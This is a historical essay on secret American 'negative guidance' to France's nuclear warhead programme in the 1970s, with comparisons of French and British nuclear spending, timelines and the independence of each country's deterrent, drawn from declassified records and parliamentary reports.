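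The French mainly wanted help with the primary (or trigger), the fission bomb that forms the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. Their missiles still carried fission warheads, which Blancard, the French armaments chief, said were much heavier than American warheads. France planned to introduce thermonuclear warheads from 1976. A lighter trigger would let a missile fly further or carry more warheads and decoys.

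The original French request covered much more than the choice of a trigger. A list that Galley submitted that summer is filed with the *Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger, 'Nuclear Cooperation with France'* (1973). The French wanted to make their triggers smaller, lighter and safer, improve the second stage, and develop light tactical weapons. They also hoped to buy American computer programs for weapon design and get classified data on how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat.

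William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, studied the list on 16 August. He noted that the French called their requests "inquiries", meaning a theoretical exchange to keep them out of dead ends. He thought the United States could probably help them avoid the major pitfalls, but he warned Kissinger that accepting even the principle of cooperation on warhead design meant "crossing a line" observed in all earlier cooperation. If Washington granted the whole list, France might get more help than Britain.

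The next day Foster told Kissinger that France had "the worst nuclear program in the world" and China the best. When Kissinger asked whether the Americans could speed the French up, Foster said the best thing would be to look at their designs without making a commitment. According to the US State Department record, Kissinger replied that Galley had asked for much the same thing when he asked the Americans to tell the French whether they were on the right track.

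Kissinger explained the method to Galley at San Clemente on 31 August. Where the Americans could not give information, he said, "we can critique what you are doing. We can say 'That's the wrong way.'" He compared it to a seminar. The French would say they had three possibilities, and the Americans would answer, "That's wrong; that's complicated." He wanted to do it this way so that his government could defend the arrangement at home. From what he, Galley and Blancard said that day, in the US State Department record, the procedure would have gone like this:

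1. French designers work out several triggers of their own and test them where they can.
2. A French official takes the options and the test results to the Americans. Galley wanted only two people on the French side to discuss warheads.
3. The American experts compare the options with what they know from their own weapons. They say which ones are wrong or needlessly complicated, but hand over no American design.
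4. The official goes home and gives an order without explaining where it came from. If a technician reported three possible ways to do something, Blancard said, the man in charge could simply answer, "I want it done this way."

Galley mentioned that France had already tested two different triggers and that both had worked. "That's no good!" Foster joked. Because both had worked, France's own tests had not settled which trigger to choose. Galley wanted to make progress by Christmas because France would be planning its 1974 tests then.

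### The meeting of 24 September 1973

Foster went to Paris on 10 September, and the Pentagon turned the results into a six-part draft programme for Schlesinger and Galley to confirm.

| Area | What the Americans planned to do |
|---|---|
| Missile effectiveness | Send two or three people to check how the French calculated whether their missiles would get through |
| Early warning | Explain the basics of radar and satellite warning, without details of the American satellite |
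| MIRV for the S3, the next land-based missile | Judge whether France could have it by 1980; give no American design information before 1 January 1974 |
| Warheads | Give "negative" guidance on the trigger, with Foster handling it personally from mid-October |
| Underground testing | Help with test equipment and techniques |
| Penetration aids | Say which of the French approaches they preferred; pass on American technology only with Schlesinger's approval |

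The Americans would help with MIRV and penetration aids the same way they helped with warheads, by commenting on French plans. The Pentagon knew that such comments could reveal American secrets. In the separate talks on nuclear safety, its experts could discuss particular devices only as far as they could without letting the French infer how American warheads worked.

Schlesinger received Galley in his office on the morning of 24 September. The Pentagon's John Walsh wrote a record of the meeting, which Scowcroft passed on to Kissinger. Schlesinger went through the six areas and said the United States was ready to help with four, but that MIRV and warheads raised difficulties. To protect the secret, the Americans would keep a single file, in the office of Schlesinger's military assistant.

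The obstacle on MIRV was that Nixon had not yet decided how far to go. Schlesinger had no authority to offer "all-out assistance", but he thought his experts could check whether the French programme was sound and likely to finish on time.

The president had only limited authority on warheads, and Schlesinger read out the Atomic Energy Act's conditions for sharing Restricted Data. One condition was that the ally make "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. This was awkward for France, which had left NATO's integrated command, and Schlesinger expected the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to notice.

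He then turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and called its constraints "obscure". He worried that if France took American advice and then tested a bomb in the atmosphere, "some persons would frown", but he did not consider this a major barrier. He concluded that the Americans could probably give negative guidance without running into the legal issue, but that it was "a delicate matter".

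Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for "negative advice", and said this was a sign of great trust in Foster. He confirmed that France would test in the atmosphere again in 1974 and expected to go underground after that. The French were keeping the planned move quiet because announcing it might increase the pressure to cancel the 1974 tests. Schlesinger said that if the nuclear cooperation leaked, it would help if people knew that its purpose was to move French tests underground. He was mostly concerned about publicity, since Foster had told him and Kissinger in August that it suited the United States for France to keep testing in the atmosphere.

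Galley then explained the French philosophy. France could have bought missiles from the United States, as the British did, but it had chosen to stay independent and manufacture everything it needed for its own defence. But it depended on American help to avoid wasting time and money on false starts. Galley promised that there would be no written trace of this help.

For Galley, independence meant that France made its own weapons, even if American experts had told it which design to abandon. Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that the programme would create "a degree of French dependence" and let Washington control the pace and volume of advice.

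Galley listed what France wanted most:

1. Help in choosing among three approaches to the primary
2. Help with MRV and MIRV
3. Missile design, especially hardening
4. Penetration aids
5. Intelligence on Soviet missile defences

He said France would not have asked how to design a warhead if it had never designed one. He accepted that only negative advice looked legally possible, but thought it would be "invaluable". "Putting myself in your place, I would do it that way," he added. The meeting ended after an hour and a quarter without firm arrangements for the exchanges.

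### Why a "no" is useful

Suppose France has three trigger designs, A, B and C, and knows that only one will make a good warhead, but not which one. Developing and testing each design takes a year and costs 100 million francs (these figures are invented). If the French try the designs one at a time, they are equally likely to succeed on the first, second or third attempt. On average they need (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 years and 200 million francs.

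Now an American expert tells them only that A is wrong. The French have two designs left and need (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 years and 150 million francs on average, which is six months and 50 million francs less than before. In the worst case they need two years instead of three. If they had planned to develop all three designs at once to save time, they would finish no sooner, but they would spend 200 million francs instead of 300 million.

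If the expert also says "no" to B, only C is left. The French then know as much as if the expert had told them that C was right, and they need one year and 100 million francs. The expert does not have to say the second "no" explicitly. If the French show all three designs and the expert criticises A and B, they will understand from the silence about C that it is the right one.

Information theory can measure how much a "no" reveals. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Identifying the right design among three equally likely ones takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. After the first "no", choosing between the remaining two takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The first "no" therefore supplied about 0.58 bits, more than a third of the information needed.

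American officials understood this. In 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt said that "a simple confirmation" would be enough for the French re-entry vehicle materials.

However, negative guidance cannot give designers an idea they have not had. If none of the three designs is any good, the French learn from three "noes" only that they must start again. Even when a design remains, they must still work out its dimensions, materials and manufacturing. Cook's 1967 hint was useful because Carayol had already thought of the design it pointed to.

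### How much advice France received

The Pentagon hesitated as soon as the September meeting ended. Scowcroft told Kissinger that advice on warheads was apparently what the French needed most urgently and what would save them the most time and money. But the Pentagon was uneasy about giving it without a formal presidential determination, and Schlesinger did not plan to go further until he heard from Kissinger. The French had asked for a meeting on 10 October solely to discuss warheads, and the Americans had postponed it until after the 18th.

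Scowcroft gave Kissinger four choices: tell the Pentagon to proceed, have Foster say that it could not proceed yet, hold for now, or talk to Schlesinger himself. Kissinger chose to talk to Schlesinger. Scowcroft's note does not record what they decided.

French and American experts met in Paris that October. Walsh writes in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director* that American comments there led the French to recognise a need, but the US government has redacted what the need was. Walsh was present when Schlesinger and Galley went through the six areas, so his statement in March 1974 that the Pentagon had done nothing about any of them is good evidence that official advice on triggers had not begun.

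Kissinger gave a different impression when Ford met Giscard in Martinique in December 1974. According to the US State Department record, he said that negative guidance "was an important aspect of what we were doing", which on its own suggests that the Americans had already given some. He was more likely describing a plan, because he went on to say that Washington had been "ready to go ahead in December" 1973 when the quarrel over energy began. Giscard asked again for help with "the warhead itself", though he knew it might be a problem with Congress. He said American cooperation would not change the French programme but would save money and time.

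In early 1975 Kissinger told Ford that "warhead guidance is difficult" and that they could leave it until last. Schlesinger agreed in February that talks on warheads raised legal problems, according to the US State Department. In June Kissinger recommended a programme to Ford that left out help with weapon design, because such help would have needed approval from Congress (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*).

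Ford accordingly excluded Restricted Data from the missile programme but allowed "basic knowledge" of how materials behave. This probably met part of France's 1973 request for data on materials under extreme conditions. By May 1976 Rumsfeld was listing this help among the programmes under way. It is the closest that American officials are known to have come to approving warhead help in these years, though general physics is much less useful than an assessment of a particular French trigger. Rumsfeld's list did not include advice on triggers.

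The French could also learn more from their own tests. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger allowed American experts to share underground testing technology, including instruments, so that France would stop testing in the atmosphere. The United States would not test any French nuclear device. Better measurements would have helped French designers compare their triggers without asking an American.

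Giscard raised negative guidance again in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. He told Ford and Kissinger that France was building submarines and MIRVs, and that it would help greatly "if you could tell more to our people negatively". The word "more" implies that French experts had already received some answers of this kind, though Giscard may have meant the missile talks, since he was talking about submarines and MIRVs. American officials had been answering French questions in those talks since the early 1970s. In the US State Department record, the government has cut parts of the exchange that followed.

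The clearest refusal came on 24 November 1975, when Sonnenfeldt told a French representative named Conze that Washington had not authorised help with the design of a "booster trigger" because such help would conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, according to a summary in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975). Two years earlier, Schlesinger had thought that negative guidance could probably avoid this conflict. It is unclear from the summary whether Conze wanted comments on French designs or something more.

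Unofficial help is harder to rule out. Ullman interviewed more than 100 former officials for his 1989 article. They told him they had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists said to French colleagues "over lunch and dinner" once they had permission to talk. Burr quotes this in an essay excerpted in the blog post *US Secretly Aided French Nuclear Program* (2020), and concludes that negative guidance may have escaped White House control. This is plausible, because a scientist could give away the answer with a shake of the head. American files are unlikely to settle the question, and Galley had promised that France would keep no written trace.

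Accounts of the programme often confuse the offer of help with the help itself. The announcement of Burr's documents, reprinted by Det danske Fredsakademi, summarises Ullman's finding as indirect, "20-questions style" help that let the French perfect their warheads. It later qualifies this, noting that negative guidance was controversial and that "it is not clear when it actually became available".

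The American records from 1973 to 1976 described here contain no example of negative guidance on a warhead. They do not show what the three approaches to the primary were, or which one France chose and why. They are also not enough to estimate how much time American advice on triggers saved, if any. Some of the evidence is still secret, including the whole of a one-page memorandum to Kissinger from A. W. Marshall of his staff, which the Office of the Historian lists between the San Clemente meeting and Galley's September visit.

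Blancard said at San Clemente that French submarines would receive thermonuclear warheads in 1976, and they did. He gave that date before any negative guidance on triggers is known to have started. France may have chosen its trigger without help, or a few words from Foster may have kept it on schedule.

In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, Tertrais notes that Giscard mentioned negative guidance in his memoirs in 1991. But Tertrais concludes from the public record that the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed alone. The evidence supports him on the design. His second claim is easier to satisfy, because French designers could eventually have found the right trigger by trying all three, and negative guidance was meant to spare them those attempts.

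### Was it legal?

Schlesinger's argument depended on a distinction between American information and an American opinion about French information. An American expert could tell the French that one of their own drawings was wrong without directly revealing anything about an American weapon.

This argument is weak because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject and makes no exception for short answers. An American judgment on a trigger was valuable because it drew on secret American tests and designs. The more reliable the advice, the harder it was to claim that no Restricted Data had changed hands. The Pentagon wanted a formal determination by the president, which suggests that its officials were not confident of the distinction either.

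France may have met the Act's "substantial progress" test. It had exploded hydrogen bombs by 1973, and Kennedy had called it a nuclear power under the Act in 1963. But it had no agreement with the United States covering weapon design, like the one Britain signed in 1958. Nixon could have negotiated one and sent it to Congress, but Congress might have rejected it, and submitting it would have revealed the secret help.

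The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a smaller obstacle. Its ban on helping other countries build nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and Tertrais notes that the treaty acknowledged France as an existing one. Schlesinger's worry about atmospheric tests fits better with the 1963 test ban treaty, which forbade its members to encourage such tests.

The public argument began in May 1989, when Ullman published his article. He wrote that the programme "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", citing the 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. But he conceded that much of the technology was unclassified, and that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design to stay within the law. He wrote that this differed sharply from the help given to Britain, which routinely exchanged weapon designs with the United States.

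President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation the same day and denied that it was illegal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House and the State Department traced it to the 1961 agreement with France. They said the two countries had suspended exchanges in 1966 and resumed them in 1972, and that all of it had been "entirely consistent" with the Atomic Energy Act. They objected to the word "covert", saying that both governments knew about the cooperation and that it was not an intelligence activity. A Pentagon spokesman said American and French technicians had met several times a year since 1972 to make French missiles more effective and more likely to survive an attack.

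The newspaper sided with the government on one point, criticising Ullman for leaving out Kennedy's request to Congress in September 1961 to permit exchanges of sensitive information with France. But Kennedy had asked for exchanges to help with NATO planning and training French forces. The 1961 agreement also covered protection against nuclear effects and the operation of delivery systems, which could justify much of the missile programme, but it did not cover warhead design.

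The official reply therefore answered Ullman's claims about missiles but not those about triggers. If American experts used Restricted Data to tell the French which trigger was wrong, the 1961 agreement did not authorize it, and Ullman's charge is probably right. If Washington offered this advice but never gave it, most of the charge does not hold. Tertrais judges that the United States may have violated the spirit of its own law on some nuclear issues, "if not at times the letter". He adds that a 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement brought the nuclear exchanges into line with American law, which implies that some earlier exchanges had gone beyond what the law allowed.

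## What each path cost in money and time

Between 1965 and 1970 France committed about a fifth of its defence budget to strategic nuclear forces. Britain spent about 6 per cent of its own in 1965–66, and it had missile submarines four years before France. Buying American missiles explains much of this difference, but Britain had also paid for its bombs and bombers earlier.

### What France spent

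The French parliament approved money for major weapons in programme laws covering several years, which authorised the government to place orders and pay for them later. Taittinger (1970), in *Projet de loi de programme relative aux équipements militaires*, a report to the French Senate, compared the plans with the results. The first law, for 1960–64, set aside 6,348 million francs for the strategic nuclear force, but the government eventually authorised 12,281 million, nearly twice as much. Taittinger wrote that rising prices could not explain the law's overruns and that the forecasts had been faulty.

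The enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was a large part of the problem. Its authorisations for those years rose from 1,400 million to 3,500 million francs, and the cost kept growing. Alan Smith's *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a secret CIA article from the mid-1960s, gave the official French estimate as 5,037 million francs ($1,028 million). Unofficial estimates were 6,000 million francs or more (about $1.2 billion).

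Smith compared Pierrelatte with American plants of roughly the same size from the late 1940s, which had cost $500–600 million, or $800–900 million in 1960s prices. He concluded that Pierrelatte would cost 25 to 50 per cent more than its American equivalent. The 50 per cent figure compares the unofficial estimate of $1.2 billion for Pierrelatte with the lower American figure of $800 million. On the official figure, Pierrelatte would cost 14 to 29 per cent more. Smith did not count improvements in technology since the 1940s, which would have made a new American plant cheaper still.

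The second programme law covered 1965–70, when France was building all three parts of its force at once. Taittinger's figures, rounded to the nearest million francs, show where the money went:

| Item | Planned | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | 6,697 | 5,727 |
| Warhead design and manufacture | 5,499 | 5,433 |
| Nuclear tests | 3,442 | 3,519 |
| Land prototype of the submarine reactor | 277 | 269 |
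| Missiles, test ranges and military space work | 5,362 | 8,570 |
| Mirage IV bombers, spare parts and electronics | 2,932 | 3,228 |
| Submarines, their base and a radio station | 1,674 | 3,061 |
| General studies | 1,500 | 1,397 |
| Total | 27,383 | 31,203 |

Spending on missiles exceeded the plan by 3.2 billion francs, more than any other item. Some of that was inflation, but Taittinger calculated an overrun of about 48 per cent even in 1964 prices. The submarines also cost much more than planned, partly because France ordered a fourth one. The nuclear items together came in slightly below plan. In *Projet de loi de programme relative aux équipements militaires*, the Senate finance committee's report on the same bill, Coudé du Foresto (1970) credited this to the smooth running of the Pierrelatte plant.

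The new test centre in the Pacific officially cost 2,165 million francs to set up. The Financial Times' *France's Tests Cost of Nuclear Centre in the Pacific Is High*, from July 1966, reported that *Le Monde* put the true figure at between 3,000 and 3,500 million. The cost was high partly because the government was determined to have the centre ready by 1 July 1966. The nuclear force also took up scarce researchers. According to the armed forces minister, Messmer, it employed nearly 3,000, almost a tenth of all those in France.

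Coudé du Foresto put the whole defence budget for 1965–70 at 145.3 billion francs. The 31.2 billion for strategic forces was about 21 per cent of that, although this compares authorisations with payments. Nuclear weapons took a larger share of the money for new equipment. *The Economics of Defence in France and the UK*, by the economist Ron Smith (2013), puts that share at half in 1967.

Much of the money for France's nuclear force came out of the army's conventional equipment budget. France had planned to buy 995 AMX-30 tanks under the second programme law, but only 443 were due to arrive by the end of 1970. Authorisations for the army's conventional equipment fell 24 per cent short of the plan, while the nuclear force, including short-range weapons, received 17 per cent more than planned.

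France as a whole could afford the force. According to Coudé du Foresto's figures, defence spending fell from 5.6 per cent of national output in 1960 to 3.4 per cent in 1970, even as France built its nuclear force. The French government argued that nuclear weapons saved money because they reduced the need for a large conventional army. Coudé du Foresto agreed that giving up the thermonuclear force would mean spending as much or more on conventional forces, but he thought those forces would protect France at least as well.

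### What Britain spent

The Polaris programme stayed close to its budget. The first estimate given to Parliament was £350 million. According to Hansard (1967), the record of Parliament, the estimate had risen to £370 million by April 1967, but it now also covered a training school, a floating dock, a repair facility and some spares. The final capital cost was about £330 million from 1963 to 1972, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1985).

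According to ministers, the deterrent took about 10 per cent of the British defence budget in 1962 (Hansard, 1962) and about 6 per cent in 1965–66 (Hansard, 1966). One MP praised the Polaris force for costing only 1 per cent of the defence budget, but the defence minister, Healey, explained that this figure covered only running costs (Hansard, 1969), which were about £22.5 million a year (Hansard, 1968).

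Britain had wasted a good deal of money before it reached Polaris. A government list in Hansard (1965) gives the cost of the missiles it had cancelled:

| Missile | Cancelled | Cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Steel Mark II | December 1959 | 0.8 |
| Blue Streak | April 1960 | 84.0 |
| Medium-range surface-to-surface missile | August 1962 | 32.1 |
| Skybolt | December 1962 | 27.0 |
| Total | | 143.9 |

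The total equals more than two-fifths of what Britain later spent on Polaris. Blue Streak was the most expensive because Britain was developing it at home. The original estimate was £50.75 million for ten years of work (Hansard, 1969), but Britain spent £65 million in less than five years and another £19 million winding the project down. The government warned against counting all the money on its list as lost, because some later projects built on the cancelled ones and much of the rest had paid for useful knowledge (Hansard, 1963).

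Britain later spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that helped Polaris get past Soviet missile defences and entered service in 1982, according to Hansard (1983). In 1984–85 prices, Chevaline and new motors for the missiles together cost about £2 billion, compared with very roughly £3.3 billion for the original Polaris programme.

Buying saved money mainly because the United States had already paid to develop the missile and would keep using it. The Ministry of Defence gave this reason in *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (1980), when Britain chose Trident, another American missile, to replace Polaris. The ministry thought British industry could build a ballistic missile, but only at great expense and with much delay and uncertainty, because industry had lacked a major capability in the field since the 1960s.

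The ministry estimated that improving Polaris for Britain alone could make the missile system cost twice as much as Trident, and the result would be less capable. Keeping the old missile was also becoming expensive, because the US Navy planned to retire Polaris in 1981, after which Britain would have to pay for all the support itself. A buyer therefore saves most by using the same missile as the seller and replacing it when the seller does.

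### A comparison in pounds

The fairest comparison the figures allow is for strategic nuclear forces in a single year, 1965:

1. France authorised 4,942 million francs for its strategic force in 1965, according to Taittinger.
2. In 1966 the Financial Times converted 27,417 million francs into £2,000 million, which is about 13.7 francs to the pound.
3. At that rate, the French figure comes to 4,942 / 13.7 = £361 million.
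4. Britain was spending about £120 million a year, a figure the Conservative MP Enoch Powell used in the Commons in February 1966.
5. France was therefore committing 361 / 120, or about three times as much as Britain.

French payments lagged behind authorisations. According to Alan Smith's figures, France authorised 5.7 billion francs for its whole nuclear programme in 1964 and spent 4.8 billion. If spending on the strategic force lagged by the same proportion in 1965, France spent about £304 million on it, two and a half times as much as Britain. The French figure covers only equipment and development, while the British one also includes the defence of nuclear bases, so correcting for that difference would widen the gap again.

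The choice of year also affects the comparison, because in 1965 France was building its plants, bombers, missiles and submarines all at once, whereas Britain already had its plants and bombers. By early 1963 Britain had spent about £1,000 million on its deterrent since 1948, according to Hansard (1963). Adding the £330 million for Polaris gives £1,330 million. French authorisations for 1960–70 come to 43.5 billion francs, or about £3,200 million at the same exchange rate. On this longer count Britain still spent less than half as much as France, though the real gap was smaller because Britain spent much of its money when prices were lower.

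The benefit of buying is clearest in the missiles. France's 8,570 million francs for missiles, ranges and space work in 1965–70 comes to about £626 million. Britain's whole Polaris programme cost little more than half that. France got two kinds of missile for its money, one for silos and one for submarines, but had to pay for the submarines separately.

### Why these sums are unreliable

Alan Smith warned that cost comparisons at official exchange rates were crude, because the rates might not reflect what money bought in each country's nuclear industry. No single rate is right for the whole of the 1960s either, since Britain devalued the pound in November 1967 and France devalued the franc in August 1969. Smith preferred to measure the burden in a country's own currency. On that measure, spending on France's nuclear programme, civil and military together, rose from 0.6 per cent of national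 output in 1960 to 1.1 per cent in 1964, which he judged well within France's means.

Military and civil spending are also hard to separate, since France used many of the same mines, laboratories and plants for both. Smith found that France had spent about 19 billion francs on all nuclear work by the end of 1964. The defence budget had openly provided 6.5 billion of this, and about 2.5 billion was clearly civil. The remaining 10 billion was shared costs. Smith assigned 6 billion of that to the military, bringing the military total to 12.5 billion.

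The total would have been 6.5 billion francs if none of the shared costs were military, and 16.5 billion if all of them were. Smith could rule out the lowest figure because France had invested more in purely military plants by the end of 1963 than the defence budget had provided for nuclear work. But his choice of 6 billion depended on assumptions about each activity.

Smith's 12.5 billion is close to Taittinger's 12.3 billion for 1960–64 only by coincidence. Smith counted nuclear work since 1946 and left out the cost of building bombers and missiles. Taittinger included bombers and missiles but counted only what the government had authorised under the first programme law. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

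Governments also hid some of the costs. France had paid for its early weapons work through secret transfers. In 1962 the British defence minister, Harold Watkinson, refused to give Parliament details of nuclear weapons research and production costs, saying that disclosure would not be in the public interest. Some military costs, such as guards and military transport, were too scattered to count, and Smith allowed up to 1 billion francs for them for 1960–64. *Le coût de l'arme nucléaire et son avantage comparatif* (Fontanel and Coulomb, 2006) still found that secrecy and imprecise data made French nuclear costs difficult to analyse.

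These problems make the exact ratio between French and British spending unreliable. They are unlikely to reverse the result, because even the smallest ratio in the comparisons above is nearly two to one.

### How long each path took

The two submarine programmes started at almost the same time. Kennedy agreed at Nassau in December 1962 to sell Britain Polaris, and France authorised the first money for the submarine *Redoutable* in 1963. Britain had its first Polaris submarine operational less than six years after Nassau, according to the Ministry of Defence, and completed the force in 1970. The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) dates the start of continuous British patrols to April 1969. The *Redoutable* entered service in 1972, about nine years after its first funding.

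| Step | Britain | France | French delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missile submarine in service | 1968 | 1972 | 4 years |
| Thermonuclear warheads at sea | 1968 | 1976 | 8 years |
| Several warheads on each submarine missile | 1968 | 1984, as planned in 1973 | 16 years |

Britain's lead over France grew with each step because Britain took all three at once, sending missile submarines to sea with multiple hydrogen warheads. The Polaris A-3 missile it bought could already carry three MRV warheads, and Britain already had hydrogen bombs. France had to develop the submarine, missile and warheads itself, and it put a simpler warhead to sea first. American missiles explain only part of Britain's lead, since Britain also had American reactor technology and an older warhead programme.

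French plans also slipped. In 1966 Messmer announced that the first land-based missiles would be operational in 1969, and the government expected submarine missiles and a usable hydrogen bomb in 1970. Both kinds of missile came two years late, and hydrogen bombs reached the submarines six years late. Money caused some of the delay. A report to the French Sénat on the 1969 budget found that rising operating costs had set the nuclear programme back by more than six months on average.

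Britain looks slower if the count starts in November 1955, when it placed the first contracts for Blue Streak. It then took about thirteen years to get a ballistic missile force under its own command, and it lost seven of those years on Blue Streak and Skybolt. A British company might have supplied another missile after Skybolt. One MP claimed in January 1963 that two industrial teams had already worked out the basics, but the government replied that Polaris would be quicker and cheaper.

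In May 1976 Rumsfeld told Ford that secret American help, if it came promptly, could save the French "up to three to five years, as well as considerable expense", but he gave no calculation. Galley had hoped in 1973 to save five or six years.

Foster, who ran the exchanges, told the French in August 1973 that American help had already saved them "some time and some money", but gave no amounts. According to the US State Department record of that meeting, France expected to have decoys by 1976 but no chaff. Blancard, the armaments chief, feared that developing chaff would take a great many expensive tests and still leave him without proof that it worked. The Americans had already done that work, and sharing it might save France money. But Kissinger and Ford deliberately gave help slowly, so France probably saved less time than Rumsfeld thought possible.

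### The people near the test sites

The budgets do not include the harm to people who lived near the French tests. France tested first in the Algerian Sahara and then, from 1966, at Mururoa in French Polynesia. The Financial Times reported that France's agreement with Algeria allowed it to use the Saharan site for another year, but that the French government moved to the Pacific because Algerians were so hostile to further atmospheric tests. Mururoa was further from large populations, but people lived on the islands around it. The main rear base was on Tahiti, about 750 miles from Mururoa, and a forward base was on Hao atoll, about 280 miles away.

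French officials treated the Pacific tests as a success. Taittinger wrote in 1970 that they had taken place in excellent conditions, and his cost breakdown includes nothing for medical care or compensation. In August 1973 Galley told journalists in Tahiti that France would not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere.

*Nuclear France* (Pelopidas 2024) includes a chapter by Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed on the radiation that Polynesians received and the compensation of victims. Another chapter, by Austin Cooper, examines why French officials did not build a test site in Corsica in 1960. People in Algeria and Polynesia bore the risks of testing instead. A full account of the national path's cost would have to include their illnesses and the compensation owed to them, neither of which was included in the programme laws of the 1960s.

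### Spending today

Both countries are still paying for nuclear forces. According to Plassard's report to the National Assembly, *Défense : préparation de l'avenir*, the French budget bill for 2026 provided 57.1 billion euros for defence. Nuclear weapons account for only part of that sum.

A speaker in a Commons debate in June 2025 put the "defence nuclear enterprise" at around 20 per cent of the defence budget, according to Westminster Brief's *UK Nuclear Deterrent*. This figure came from a politician, not an auditor, and may cover more spending than the 6 per cent figure that ministers gave for 1965–66. Although Britain buys American missiles, it still has to pay for submarines, and it is now building the new Dreadnought class, which Parliament approved in July 2016. The Ministry of Defence pointed out in 1980 that the submarines cost much more than the missiles in almost any submarine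 missile force.

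## How independent and how credible each force was

Britain paid much less than France for its nuclear force and depended much more on the United States. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because "independent" has four possible meanings. It can mean that a government can order a launch without asking anyone, that it can build and maintain its weapons at home, that it can keep them working if a foreign supplier cuts it off, or that it can oppose its allies on other matters without putting its weapons at risk.

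On the evidence, the two countries rate roughly as follows:

| Kind of independence | Britain, about 1970 | Britain, 2026 | France, about 1970 | France, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a launch | High | High | High | High |
| Building and maintaining the weapons | Medium | Medium | Fairly high | High |
| Surviving a cut-off | Uncertain | Low in the long run | Fairly high | High |
| Freedom in foreign policy | Medium | Medium | High | High |

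### Who can order a launch

The Nassau terms left the British government to decide alone when its supreme national interests were at stake. The same is true of Polaris's successor, Trident. According to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*, no ally can lock the missiles or veto their use. Once a submarine has left its base at Faslane in Scotland, it can stay at sea for months and fire without outside help. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) warns much more strongly about British dependence but also says that the prime minister can launch alone.

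In France, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A 1964 decree gave the president authority over the strategic air forces, then the only French forces with nuclear weapons, and a 1996 decree formally extended this authority to every French nuclear weapon. According to *France: Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Pelopidas, 2019), the president would probably give the order from a command post under the Élysée Palace. It would go to the chief of the defence staff and then through an operations centre to the bombers or submarines. If the president could not act, the prime minister would take over, followed by the defence minister. The rest of the line of succession is secret.

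Pelopidas warns that this account comes mostly from officials, who have a professional duty to make the system look reliable. France has no freedom of information law that would let outsiders check it. The system failed at least once. Apparently during a drill, a faulty display showed the crew of a Mirage IV at Orange, in southern France, that their mission was real, and they took off with a nuclear bomb. Following procedure, they ignored repeated orders to return and turned back only when they found no tanker at the refuelling point. De Gaulle's chief of staff did not tell him about the incident. No foreign government could veto a French launch, but the president's own control was weaker than the decree suggested.

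### Who can build and maintain the weapons

Britain builds its submarines and warheads and gets the missiles from the United States, as it did in the 1960s. Chatham House notes that Trident missiles return to America every few years for maintenance by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Britain also buys the aeroshells, the outer casings for its warheads, from the United States. The British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) adds that the new Dreadnought submarines will have a missile compartment of shared British-American design, navigation equipment from Lockheed Martin and fire control from General Dynamics. CND opposes the programme, but its list is consistent with Chatham House's account.

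Chatham House writes that Britain purchased its missiles, while CND writes that Britain leases them. Under either description, British submarines go to the American base at King's Bay, Georgia, to have missiles serviced or replaced.

Britain bought one complete American submarine propulsion plant under the 1958 agreement, but a British company, Rolls-Royce, now makes its submarine reactors. ISC Defence Intelligence (2026) reports that in January 2025 Rolls-Royce received a £9 billion contract to design, build and support the reactors for all the Royal Navy's submarines. A purchase can therefore help a country build its own industry if it also buys the knowledge and keeps building. Britain never did this with long-range missiles. The first Dreadnought submarine should enter service in the early 2030s and last at least 30 years, so Britain expects to use American missiles into the 2060s.

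France makes all the main parts of its force. The defence ministry's magazine, Esprit défense (2026), counts 2,700 companies in the "sovereign" network that is renewing French missiles and warheads. "Sovereign" is the ministry's own description, and French companies can still use foreign parts. In 2019 Pelopidas noted that France also used its American KC-135 tankers to relay communications to its nuclear-capable Rafale fighters.

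The first French force used much more foreign equipment, including tankers, electronics and reactor fuel. In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe add that in 1961 the Mirage IV also had to be able to carry NATO's Mark 7 nuclear bomb. The French AN11 bomb had exactly the same diameter. Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the early force was not independent.

Tertrais argues in WMD Junction that, even with secret American help, France remained more independent than Britain "ever was" in technology, industry and operations. This is compatible with much of what Pelopidas and Philippe found, because they compare France with its own claims rather than with Britain. Tertrais is right about the comparison with Britain, since France, unlike Britain, could design and produce a new missile without American consent.

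### How quickly a cut-off would bite

Estimates of how long Britain's force could operate without American help range from months to a decade or more. ISC Defence Intelligence quotes the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, which concluded in 2014 that without any American cooperation the force would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years". The UK Defence Journal expects that a cut-off would take several years, perhaps a decade or more, to seriously affect Britain's ability to act alone, because Britain has its own stockpiles, spare parts, trained staff and maintenance skills.

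Outsiders cannot check the stockpiles, but the maintenance schedule suggests that Britain's missiles would last for years after a cut-off, though probably not for decades. If missiles need to go back to America only every few years, most of those aboard submarines should keep working for some time. The force could still fail sooner if Britain ran out of something else.

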